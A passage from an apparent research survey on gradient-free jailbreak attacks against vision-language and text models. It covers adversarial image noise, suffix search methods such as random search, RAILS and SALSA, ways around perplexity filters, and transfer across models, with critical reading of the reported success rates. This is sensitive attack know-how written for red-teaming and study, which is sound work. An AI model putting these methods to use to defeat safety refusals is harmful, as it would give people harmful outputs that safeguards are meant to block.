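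Chen and colleagues argue that patches help by reducing the error in the estimate. Within one patch, a random direction has a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.018 with that patch's gradient, seven times the figure for the whole image. But if the gradient is spread evenly over the image's 49 patches, the gradient of one patch has a cosine of only 1/7 with the gradient of the whole. A patch step then has a cosine of 0.018/7 with the whole gradient, or about 0.0026, the same as a random whole-image direction. Averaging 49 whole-image directions would take 98 queries, as many as one pass over the patches, and would also reach 0.018. As long as the steps are small enough for the loss to be approximately linear, patches should therefore give no advantage for the same number of queries.

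Patches raised the success rate in practice, even for a white-box attack that used exact gradients. Exact gradients contain no estimation error, so patches must also help in some other way. They may help because a pass through 49 patches changes the image 49 times, each time with fresh information, while an ordinary step changes it once. The effect of patch size also suggests that reducing estimation error isn't the only benefit. Patches of 32 by 32 worked best. Larger patches did worse, which fits the estimation-error explanation, but patches of 24 by 24 also did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that very small patches hold too little information about the whole picture.

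They also adapted ZOO, an older search method, to the same task. It succeeded on 86% of requests to MiniGPT-4, compared with 95% for their own method.

### Results with one image per request

Chen and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests, each paired with a random photograph, on three open VLMs from 2023 with 7-billion-parameter language models. They used a GPT-4 model to judge the answers.

| Model | Original photograph | Gaussian-noise image | Zer0-Jack | Exact gradients |
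|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 11% | 10% | 95% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1% | 0% | 90% | 91% |
| INF-MLLM1 | 1% | 0% | 88% | 86% |

The low success rates of the random Gaussian-noise images show that the search made a difference, and that these models did not stop refusing just because they received a meaningless picture. A version of MiniGPT-4 with a 70-billion-parameter language model was no safer, and the attack succeeded on 92% of requests.

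Chen and colleagues ran a new search for every request, so these rates do not measure whether any of the images would work on another request. Their published algorithm also has no projection step and no noise budget, so the rates are not comparable with those of attacks limited to 16/255.

Zer0-Jack and the white-box attack, which uses exact gradients, differed by only one or two percentage points on 100 requests. A gap that small could easily be chance, and both methods were close to the maximum. When Chen and colleagues gave the white-box attack patch updates as well, it did better than Zer0-Jack.

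On a second set of 168 requests, called MM-SafetyBench-T, the success rates were higher, at 98.2%, 95.8% and 96.4%. But the models also refused less often to begin with. MiniGPT-4's answers counted as harmful for 39.9% of requests with the original images and 44.0% with Gaussian noise. The overall rate doesn't show how much the attack's effect varied by topic. On political lobbying, 11 of the 15 requests succeeded without any attack and all 15 succeeded with it. On illegal activity, the attack raised the number from 2 of 10 to all 10.

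The searches took 55 iterations on average, compared with 40 to 50 with exact gradients. It is unclear whether an iteration means changing one patch, which would make 55 iterations 110 queries, or a pass through all 49 patches, which would make them 5,390. Chen and colleagues put the cost of attacking GPT-4o at about $0.80 per request, using a jailbreak prompt as well.

Even the higher number is small for a search whose directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient. Such a low cosine slows progress but does not prevent it, and the task was fairly easy. The attack had to work on only one request, could change the pixels by any amount, and needed only to make a short opening phrase likely.

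Zeroth-order attacks also save memory, because they do not store the intermediate values needed to calculate a gradient. For MiniGPT-4 with a 13-billion-parameter language model, Chen and colleagues report that their zeroth-order attack used 22 gigabytes, compared with 31 for the white-box attack. With the 70-billion-parameter version, their attack used 63 gigabytes, while the white-box attack did not fit on their hardware. The savings help testers who run open models on a small budget, but not those who attack hosted models, because the provider supplies the memory.

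### Results with one image for many requests

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, attempted a universal attack, which is harder. Their method, ZO-SPSA, changes the whole image at every step, without patches, to raise the probability of a small set of chosen replies. It uses the sign step and projection described above. They tested it on InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which are also from 2023 and use language models with 13 billion parameters.

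In the main test of generality, an image was built for each model using 66 harmful requests and then tried on 100 other requests. People judged the models' answers.

| Model | Success on unseen requests | Time to build the image |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83% | 10.3 hours |
| LLaVA | 73% | 19.4 hours |
| MiniGPT-4 | 60% | 29.5 hours |

The noise in this test had no limit. Guan and colleagues do not report how often the same 100 requests succeeded with an unaltered image, so the table does not show how much the noise contributed to the success rate.

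The ZO-SPSA paper gives the budget as 50,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) in one place and 50,000 iterations in another. Each iteration needs at least two passes, so 50,000 iterations would take at least 100,000 passes. In a separate comparison, ZO-SPSA took between 22 and 55 hours per model, while a white-box attack with 5,000 iterations took between 3 and 9 hours. ZO-SPSA used less memory, for example 30 gigabytes instead of 62 on LLaVA.

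A second test did include unaltered images. It used the 40 harmful instructions from Qi, Henderson and colleagues' white-box study, with GPT-4o as the judge. "X-risk" means malicious behaviour towards humanity as a whole.

| Model and image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | X-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, clean | 5.0% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| InstructBLIP, 16/255 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
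| InstructBLIP, no limit | 80.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA, clean | 12.2% | 40.0% | 15.4% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA, 16/255 | 34.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA, no limit | 70.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, clean | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, 16/255 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, no limit | 80.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

The effect varies by model and type of request. With a budget of 16/255, success on violence and crime rose by 62.5 percentage points on InstructBLIP and 47.1 on LLaVA. On LLaVA's X-risk requests, the unaltered image already succeeded 44.0% of the time, and the attack raised this to 44.4%, which is practically no effect. Even a budget of 64/255 raised it only to 50.0%. The success rate under attack can therefore greatly overstate the attack's effect if it is reported without the rate for the unaltered image.

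Some of the differences must be noise in the measurement or the search. Any image allowed under a limit of 64/255 is also allowed with no limit, so a reliable search should do at least as well with no limit. Yet MiniGPT-4's rate for identity attacks was 92.3% at 64/255 and 80.0% with no limit. With 40 instructions divided among four categories, a few answers can change a category's rate by 20 points.

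The clean rates for MiniGPT-4 are also questionable. They are identical to the rates Qi, Henderson and colleagues reported in 2023 (26.2% for identity attacks and 48.9% for disinformation), so Guan and colleagues may have copied them instead of measuring them again with their own judge. If so, part of MiniGPT-4's apparent increase could come from a difference in judging.

### Whether the search did the work

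Guan and colleagues report that the loss in their search moved up and down within a range, although it should fall in a successful search. They take this to mean that the search had reached a region where further changes brought little improvement, and say that it did not need to converge to produce working images. Alternatively, much of the final noise may have been the accumulated effect of random steps.

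The arithmetic makes this plausible. They set the step size, α, to 1 but do not say on what scale. If it means one level out of 255, then 25,000 steps in purely random directions would move a typical pixel value about 158 levels from its starting point, ignoring the ends of the range. The useful part of each step is tiny compared with the random part, so the image would look mostly random even if the search was working.

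Longer searches also did not reliably produce stronger attacks. Guan and colleagues tried two variations of their method and measured how often the model continued a text fragment with something toxic.

| Iterations | Gaussian directions, h = 0.00001 | Directions of +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 54.0% | 36.9% |
| 20,000 | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| 30,000 | 36.0% | 49.7% |
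| 40,000 | 47.2% | 35.2% |

The paper does not name the model, but the 54.0% result matches its main result for MiniGPT-4 almost exactly, in every type of toxicity measured. MiniGPT-4's rate with an unaltered image was 34.8%, so several of these searches achieved very little. Someone who picks the best of five stopping points after seeing the test results will overstate what the attack can do. A tester should choose the stopping point on one set of requests and report the result on another.

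LLaVA's results on the same kind of test were different but equally puzzling. Its rate of toxic continuations rose from 9.2% with a clean image to 61.4% with a noise limit of 16/255, then stayed between 60.1% and 61.3% at larger limits and with no limit. Images built on the other two models had nearly the same effect on LLaVA. All these images may have exploited the same weakness, or LLaVA may respond this way to noisy images in general. Guan and colleagues do not report a test with random noise, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

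Such a test would add random noise of the same size to the same photograph, with as many tries as the search had. Random noise can be surprisingly effective when only the worst case counts. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 56% of questions about pictures from a test called MMStar. Its score fell to 30% when it had to answer correctly on all 50 randomly altered versions of each picture, and to 18.3% when the noise was built with exact gradients. Both kinds of noise had a budget of 4/255. Random noise therefore produced more than two thirds of the drop that gradient-based noise did, although these were ordinary questions and refusals may respond differently.

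### Dividing by a random number

Guan and colleagues' formula appears to contain a serious mistake. It uses the SPSA estimate, which divides the slope by each component of u, but the components come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), where many values lie close to zero. Dividing by 0.001 multiplies the slope by 1,000. Among 150,528 Gaussian values, about 120 would be at least that close to zero, and the estimates for those pixels would be far larger than most of the others.

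SPSA's theory requires the distribution of uᵢ to have "finite inverse moments", which roughly means that 1/uᵢ must have a finite average size. Oh and colleagues state this condition and give a random choice of +1 or −1 as one distribution that meets it. A Gaussian distribution doesn't meet it.

The mistake does no harm in this attack, however, because the algorithm keeps only the sign of each component of the estimate, and dividing by a number gives the same sign as multiplying by it. If the slope is 6 and uᵢ is −0.001, division gives −6,000 and multiplication gives −0.006. Both results are negative, so the attacker raises that pixel value by α in either case.

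Taking signs discards the sizes of the components, so the image no longer moves exactly along the direction the attacker tested. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.80, so the loss of accuracy is minor. The division would matter if someone used the formula without the sign step, or averaged several estimates before taking the sign, because a few enormous values could then dominate the result.

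### Whether an image file can carry the change

The size of h is a more serious problem. Guan and colleagues set it to 0.0001 but do not state the scale of the pixel values. Common image files store each value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. If the attack works on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so a typical change of 0.0001 is only about one fortieth of a level. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be one ten-thousandth of a level.

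Suppose every pixel value starts on a whole level. A change has to exceed half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, to survive rounding. To change a pixel by that much, its random component would have to be almost 20 standard deviations from the mean, which in practice never happens. The attacker would save x + hu and x − hu as identical files, the model would return the same loss for both apart from any noise in its output, and the estimated slope would be meaningless.

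If the attacker keeps fractional values between steps, some of the difference survives rounding. About 4% of the values, or 6,000 in a 224 by 224 image, would be close enough to a rounding boundary to round differently in the two files. The attacker would then measure the effect of changing each of those values by a whole level, which is a much cruder test than the formula is meant for.

Earlier research on image classifiers mostly considered rounding of the finished image. *DMS* (2024) explains that rounding when an image is saved can make an attack fail. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that this rounding hardly mattered when the noise was strong, but could undo very faint noise that had only just changed the model's answer. Noise of 16 or more levels should therefore survive being saved. A tiny h causes trouble earlier, during the search. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via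 Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) describes the same failure in the model's output. When a model returns coarsely rounded probabilities, the measured difference is often exactly zero and some attacks stop working.

A larger h would survive rounding but might spoil the estimate, because the loss curves more over a longer distance. Chen, Wang and Wei measured how the size of this step affected Zer0-Jack's success on MiniGPT-4:

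| Step size | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 43% | 72% | 95% | 62% | 11% |

With the smallest step, the attack did no better than the original photograph, probably because the difference between the two losses was too small for the computer to calculate accurately. The largest step also did much worse than the best one. Chen, Wang and Wei draw their directions from a sphere. If its radius is 1, the step is spread across all 3,072 values in a patch, so even the largest step changes a typical value by only 0.00018 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a twentieth of one level in an 8-bit file, so rounding would erase the change at every step size in the table.

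They write that RGB values are close enough together to treat as continuous. That is reasonable for the finished image, but not for two queries that differ by a small fraction of one RGB level. They also attacked GPT-4o through its interface, but don't explain how such small differences reached the model.

Guan and colleagues describe their attack as working under "realistic black-box constraints". They tested it on open models on their own hardware, where a program can pass fractional pixel values straight to the model. They also needed the probabilities of complete replies chosen in advance, which many black-box attackers can't obtain. Their results are evidence that a search can weaken refusals without computing a gradient, but not that someone could run the same search on a hosted model.

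A tester can check part of this by saving the two query images in a format the provider accepts, loading them again and counting the pixel values that differ. If none differ, the search depends on access to the pixels that an ordinary user of the hosted model does not have.

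## Searching for text suffixes without gradients

A text suffix avoids the rounding problem because the model receives exactly the characters the attacker sends. But an attacker can't change text in small steps, only replace one token with another, so the two-point estimate has no equivalent for text.

The number of possible changes is also very large. Llama-2, an open text model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 800,000 ways to change one token in a 25-token suffix and about 10¹¹² possible suffixes of that length. Testing every one-token change would take more queries than estimating a complete gradient for a small image one pixel value at a time.

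### Random search

Random search changes part of the suffix, queries the model and keeps the change only if the score rises. Andriushchenko and colleagues' version replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in each step.

Suppose an attacker wants a VLM to start its description of a banana with "Yellow". The suffix has two positions, each holding A, B or C, and the search changes one position at a time.

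| Step | Suffix | Log-probability of "Yellow" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A A | −6.0 | |
| 1 | B A | −4.6 | Keep |
| 2 | B B | −3.0 | Keep |
| 3 | A B | −5.1 | Reject |
| 4 | C B | −3.8 | Reject |
| 5 | B C | −4.2 | Reject |

The search is now stuck at B B, which gives "Yellow" a probability of 0.05. The only other one-token change leads back to B A, which is also worse. B B is therefore a local optimum, meaning no single allowed change improves it. A much better suffix may still exist. If C C scored −0.5, it would give "Yellow" a probability of 0.61, but the search could reach it only through C B or B C, and it has rejected both.

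Changing both tokens at once could take the search straight from B B to C C, which is one reason to replace several tokens in a step. With a real suffix, the attacker can't test every possible change, so a long run of rejected changes could mean a local optimum or bad luck. The usual remedy is to restart the search with new random choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps and 10 restarts per request, although one run was usually enough.

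Converting tokens to text and back does not always give the same tokens. A hosted model receives text, so a tester should score each suffix after this conversion.

### Starting from an easier request

An attacker can also start the search for a harder request from a suffix that already works on an easier one, a method called self-transfer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests, each placed inside a jailbreak prompt. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, random search succeeded on 50% of requests without self-transfer and 100% with it. On Gemma-7B, the rate rose from 84% to 100%.

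Llama-3-Instruct-8B reached 100% with or without self-transfer, so the benefit there was speed. The convergence curves, which plot success against the number of steps, show that most requests needed fewer than 200 steps with self-transfer, and fewer than 10% needed 4,000. On one processor, 4,000 steps took 20.9 minutes, so 200 would take about one minute. These figures leave out the steps and time needed to find the first suffix, which a test report should include.

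Self-transfer did not help on R2D2, a model trained to resist suffix attacks. The same combination of prompt, search and self-transfer succeeded on only 12% of requests.

### What a gradient adds

The usual white-box method for comparison is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and three co-authors introduced in 2023. GCG represents each position in the suffix as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient with respect to this list gives a prediction for every possible replacement:

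predicted fall in loss = gⱼ(current token) − gⱼ(new token)

Here gⱼ(v) is the gradient entry for token v at position j. GCG shortlists the most promising replacements at each position, typically 256, and draws 512 candidate suffixes from these lists. It then runs the model on all 512 and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Over 500 steps, this takes 256,000 runs.

The prediction is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while replacing a token is a jump from 0 to 1. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient as a weak signal and points out that GCG uses it only to make the shortlist. An attacker who can see the model's output probabilities can choose the shortlist at random and run the second stage unchanged.

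Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, measured how much the success rate falls without gradients. On Llama-2-7B, their improved version of GCG succeeded on 94% of requests after 1,000 steps, and on 78% when it used random candidates instead of the gradient. The original GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded on 56%. The two improved versions seem to have used different losses, so the gradient may account for less than the full 16-point gap.

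Adding a single space to the start of the target phrase made at least as much difference. Llama-2 normally begins its replies with a space, which the original phrase left out. Including it raised GCG's success rate from 56% to 76%, with no other changes. These rates count replies that match the target phrase exactly, whether or not the rest of the reply is harmful.

### Guidance from a surrogate

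An attacker without the target's weights can use a surrogate model to shortlist candidate suffixes. The main attack by Sitawarin and colleagues used an open model, Vicuna-7B, to propose 128 candidates at each step and select the best 32. The target model then scored those 32, and the attack used the scores to choose which one to keep. An ordinary surrogate attack sends the target only the finished suffix.

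With a limit of 25,000 queries per request, human judges found that the surrogate-guided search produced harmful answers from Llama-2-7B on 48% of 50 requests. Random search without a surrogate succeeded on 26%, but it cost an estimated $0.60 per success compared with $1.54, because it did not need a second model. Training the surrogate to imitate the target lowered success on Llama-2-7B to 42% but raised it on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 78% to 84%.

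Hayase and colleagues tried instead to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct write 574 harmful strings word for word. At each step, they scored 8,192 candidates with a surrogate model and sent 32 to the target. They succeeded on 86.0% of the strings for at most 20 cents each, but the starting text they designed had produced 28% of the strings before any search, so the search accounts for only part of this success.

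The paper also describes a version that needs no surrogate. It tries one replacement at every position, then uses the rest of that step's queries on the position where the loss fell most. This took roughly half as many queries as spreading them over all positions.

Both groups' attacks on OpenAI models stopped working after the interface change in March 2024. The comparison on Llama-2-7B is still useful because that model's weights are public.

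### Genetic search

Genetic search can work with text-only access. It keeps a population of suffixes, combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) used it in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* to look for one suffix that would work on many requests to Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The search scored each suffix by converting the model's reply and a target reply into vectors and measuring the angle between them. This gives a graded score even when every reply is a refusal, but a reply on the right topic may score well without being harmful. Each score used 50 requests. With 10 to 30 suffixes per generation and 100 generations, the search took 50,000 to 150,000 queries.

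Lapid and colleagues report that the attack worked on both models. Sitawarin and colleagues question the Llama-2 result because they learned from Lapid's team that a custom system message had made the model more likely to agree. The code was not public, so they could not compare the methods fairly. Newer work on genetic suffix search includes *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026).

### Searching across tokenizers

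GCG computes gradients over one model's token vocabulary, so combining gradients from models with different vocabularies is difficult. A search that uses only scores can give every model the same text, which each model then tokenizes in its own way.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) built RAILS on this idea in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. At each step, RAILS makes 1,024 random variations of the current suffix, scores them all and moves to the best one. In their description, it moves even if that variation is worse than the current suffix. In the banana example, this rule would allow a move from B B to C B and then to C C.

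RAILS also changes the score. If the model's most likely reply departs from the target phrase, every later token in the phrase receives a fixed penalty, so the search concentrates on the first mistake. After the search, RAILS picks the 50 suffixes with the lowest loss and 50 more from different points in the search. A judge model checks which of them produce harmful answers on the model used for the search, and up to 20 go forward to the final test.

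RAILS succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92.7% to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 100% to Vicuna-7B, Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B, all older open text models. The attacker had up to 20 tries per request. A comparison on Llama-2, with 250,000 model evaluations for each method, shows where the success came from:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG, with gradients | 45% ± 5 |
| RAILS search alone, one suffix | 42% ± 4 |
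| RAILS with selection from the search history, one suffix | 78% ± 3 |
| Full RAILS, several suffixes | 80% ± 2 |

The search alone did about as well as GCG. Nearly all the improvement came from using a judge to choose among the suffixes already tried. GCG did not use a judge this way in the comparison, so the results do not show that searching without gradients is better.

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that better selection helps GCG too. They replaced one 500-step search with ten 30-step searches, then continued the best four for 50 steps each, keeping the total at 500 steps. They wanted one suffix for many requests, so they favoured suffixes that did well on the hardest ones. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When they chose the final suffix by its average loss instead, the rate was only 55.0%, so running many short searches did not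 account for the whole gain.

Nurlanov and colleagues describe RAILS as quick on weaker models. It first succeeded on Vicuna after 12 steps on average, but each step tests 1,024 suffixes, so that is more than 12,000 evaluations. Llama-2 took 173 steps on average, or about 177,000 evaluations. That may be practical on one's own hardware, but it is a lot of queries to send to a hosted model.

To attack closed models, RAILS searched for suffixes on several open models at once and then tried them on the target. It succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo. The corresponding rates for GCG were 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5%.

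The GPT-4 result came from a different set of open models than the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The set that did best on those two models succeeded on only 12.2% of requests to GPT-4, worse than GCG. Someone attacking a new model would not know in advance which set to use.

### Sampling suffixes from a learned distribution

Another approach is to learn from suffixes that earlier searches have found. *SALSA* (Rajput et al., 2026) trains a variational autoencoder, a small neural network, on 1,686 GCG suffixes from three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B). The network learns to compress each suffix into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. Given random numbers, it then produces new suffixes. The harmful request is not an input to the network, so it needs no new search for each request.

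Rajput and colleagues tried 100 suffixes on each of 100 requests and counted a request as a success if any reply was harmful. None of the training suffixes came from the target models. The success rates were 96% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 100% for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% for GPT-4o. AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier suffix generator, reached at most 22% on GPT-4o.

The number of tries explains much of this. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, a single suffix succeeded on only 5% of requests. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, the rates would be close to the ones they measured:

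| Suffixes tried per request | Measured success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The network therefore produces many weak suffixes rather than a few reliable ones. Rajput and colleagues report that generating them takes 0.041 seconds per request, compared with 367 seconds for GCG. The 0.041 seconds doesn't include the time needed for the target to answer up to 100 prompts per request and for a judge to read the answers.

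The next table compares what each method needs. The query counts are not directly comparable, because some searches looked for a suffix for one request and others for many.

| Method | Needed from the target | Also needed | Scale in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | Memory for gradients | About 256,000 model runs |
| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | First-token log-probability | A jailbreak prompt, in most of their tests | Up to 10,000 steps per run |
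| Surrogate-guided search (Sitawarin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities of a target phrase | An open surrogate model | Up to 25,000 queries per request |
| Genetic search (Lapid and colleagues) | Reply text | A model that turns text into vectors | 50,000 to 150,000 queries for one universal suffix |
| RAILS, direct search (Nurlanov and colleagues) | Log-probabilities of a target phrase | A judge model | Up to about 614,000 evaluations |
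| Learned distribution (Rajput and colleagues) | Reply text | Suffixes from earlier searches | Up to 100 queries per request |

### Suffixes on vision-language models

All the gradient-free results above come from text-only requests, although some of the targets, such as GPT-4o, also accept images. The main evidence on suffixes for VLMs comes from white-box searches.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) used GCG to build suffixes on two open VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed higher when the models shared a language model. The choice of vision encoder made little difference, unsurprisingly, since the VLMs received no image. The results show that suffix attacks can work on the language model inside a VLM, but not that they still work when an image is present.

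Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *GhostPrompt* that suffixes built with one fixed image often fail with others. Their method alternates between changing the image to make the current suffix less effective and improving the suffix against that harder image. To use gradients on text, it represents each position in the suffix as a weighted mixture of tokens, then picks the token with the largest weight at the end.

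The researchers tested the suffixes with new photographs on four older open VLMs. With "Yes" as the target reply, their method succeeded 64% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and 36% on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 40% and 30% for GCG. A search that simply used more training images, 1,000 in all, levelled off at a lower success rate.

The questions were harmless and one of the other target replies was "I'm sorry", so these were not jailbreaks. "Yes" is also the right answer to some questions about a picture, so part of the 64% may not be due to the suffix. The experiment still gives testers a good reason to try a suffix with several images, including ones the search did not use.

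Other attacks change the text and the image together. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*, Pi, Yang and colleagues compare the target with a model that has no safety training, and use the differences to find tokens that safety training has made less likely. These tokens guide the suffix search. The attack also puts a readable phrase in the image and adjusts its wording and appearance. Pi and colleagues report better transfer to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL than with earlier methods. A tester would also need to run the suffix and the image separately to learn which part of such an attack matters.

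### When to use noise and when to use a suffix

With white-box access, image noise is usually easier to optimize than text, as it was in Carlini and colleagues' early attacks, because gradients guide changes to pixels much better than changes to tokens. Zeng and colleagues also say that the discreteness of text limits their method.

The advantage of attacking the image is less clear without access to gradients, because estimating them over a whole image is slow and may depend on pixel differences that rounding erases. If the provider returns first-token log-probabilities, random search on a text suffix is the simpler test to run first.

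Another reason to prefer a suffix is that a service may resize or compress an uploaded picture before the model sees it, which can weaken the adversarial noise. An attacker who knows about the processing can prepare for it. *VisInject*, for example, adds a little random noise while building the image so that the attack still works after rounding to 8-bit values. A tester should at least upload the finished image the same way an ordinary user would.

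Filters for odd text favour noise, because the written request can stay ordinary. These filters often use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If every token in a text has a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity is 10. When Zeng and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, prompts with GCG suffixes had a perplexity of about 3,243, and only 5.9% of attacks succeeded with a filter in place. Readable prompts written by another language model had a perplexity of about 27 and succeeded 43.3% of the time.

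Perplexity filters don't stop every suffix. Nurlanov and colleagues used a filter strict enough to reject 5% of real users' prompts, and RAILS still succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 14% for GCG. A long stretch of ordinary text can also hide a strange suffix, because perplexity is an average. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the ordinary part of the prompt, their attack's perplexity fell from 865 to 49 and its success rate against the filter rose from 12.7% to 45.9%.

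The number of queries an attack needs depends more on whether it aims at one request or many than on whether it uses noise or text. With self-transfer and a jailbreak prompt, most suffix searches by Andriushchenko and colleagues took fewer than 200 steps, but each was for a single request. Guan and colleagues took 10.3 hours to build a universal image for InstructBLIP, after which each attack took 0.91 seconds. A long search for a universal image or suffix can therefore be worthwhile if the result works on enough new requests.

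## Testing whether one image or suffix works across requests and models

In papers, "universal" can mean that an attack works on new requests, that the same noise works when added to new photographs, or that the attack works on new models. Success of one kind is weak evidence of the others, so each claim needs its own test.

### A separate test for each claim

Suppose a tester wants noise that makes a VLM begin its answers with "Yellow", and has 100 harmless questions, 20 photographs and five models. The search uses 60 questions, ten photographs and model A. The tester uses ten more questions to decide when to stop. That leaves 30 questions, ten photographs and four models that have played no part in the search. The tester then changes one thing at a time, with these invented results:

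| What is new | Questions | Photographs | Models | "Yellow" without noise | "Yellow" with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 old | 10 old | A | 1% | 95% |
| Questions | 30 new | 10 old | A | 1% | 80% |
| Photographs | 60 old | 10 new | A | 1% | 35% |
| Models | 60 old | 10 old | B to E | 4% | 6% |
| Everything | 30 new | 10 new | B to E | 4% | 5% |

This noise works on 80% of new questions, so a paper could call it universal. But it works much less well on new photographs and has almost no effect on other models.

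The new questions must differ from the earlier ones in more than wording, so rewordings of the same question belong on the same side of the split. A stricter test holds out whole topics, since the universal image built by Qi, Henderson and colleagues worked best on topics close to its target texts. The tester should also report each model separately, because one model that rarely refuses can raise the average. Pairing each of 30 questions with ten photographs gives 300 replies but still only 30 different questions, so one easy question can add ten successes.

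Attackers who upload their own image can keep using one that works, so whether the noise also works on new photographs matters mainly to an attacker who wants to add it to pictures that other people take or send. Qi, Henderson and colleagues reused a finished image, as did Guan and colleagues, so their tests covered new requests but not new photographs.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested universal images on more than 40 open VLMs. The researchers made 18 of these models by combining six language models with three types of vision encoder, which helped them check whether a shared part made transfer more likely.

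The researchers used three sets of harmful requests. AdvBench, a common test set, supplied 416 requests for building images and 104 for testing them. A second set of the same size came from conversations collected by Anthropic, and a third, written by AI models, had about 48,000 requests for building and 12,000 for testing. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%. A score of 40% is an average rating, not the share of requests that succeeded.

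The researchers first used exact gradients to attack 30 VLMs one at a time. Each image took fewer than 500 steps to build and worked on the model it was built on, but none worked on any other model. This was true even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and regardless of the requests, the starting image, or whether the language model had received safety training.

Attacking several models at once did not make an image transfer to other models either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized three images, each against a different group of eight VLMs. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even for new requests, but failed on every model they tested outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

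One possible reason is that an image can vary in too many ways. The researchers estimate that there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, while the number of possible images of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly two million digits. A search over that many images can find one that exploits the peculiarities of eight models at once without finding a weakness they share with a ninth. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it suggests that restricting the image might help more than adding models.

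### Where transfer did appear

Some images did transfer between near-copies of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues compared four existing VLMs that shared a starting point, three of which had extra training data. An image built on the model without extra data raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built on.

Further training on the same data weakened the image's effect. An image built on a model trained once on its data scored about 87.5% on that model. The same image scored about 40% on a version trained three times on the data, compared with 30% for that version without an attack.

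The attack worked better with larger groups of near-copies. The researchers took nine closely related VLMs, built an image on eight and tested it on the ninth. Most of the models tested this way scored close to the maximum.

The exception was a model trained in two stages, first the projector alone and then the projector and language model together. In the other eight models, both were trained from the beginning. No image transferred to the two-stage model, even when the image was made using all eight others. Because its projector was trained differently, the researchers suspect that the way image vectors enter the language model affects transfer.

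An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a closed model. A company that lightly retrains an open model and offers it as a hosted service may be more exposed, because the attacker can make similar versions of the same open model.

The results conflict with an earlier claim by Niu, Ren and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that images built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the earlier team gave no success rates for ordinary images. The reported rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to what the Schaeffer team's own models scored without any attack. The Schaeffer team also gave LLaVA the text of one published success without the image, and the reply was nearly the same.

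Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable images exist. They write that they could not try more sophisticated attacks, and that a different way of optimising the image might have changed their findings.

### An image designed to transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* describes such an attack, called UltraBreak. It restricts the image and relaxes the target reply.

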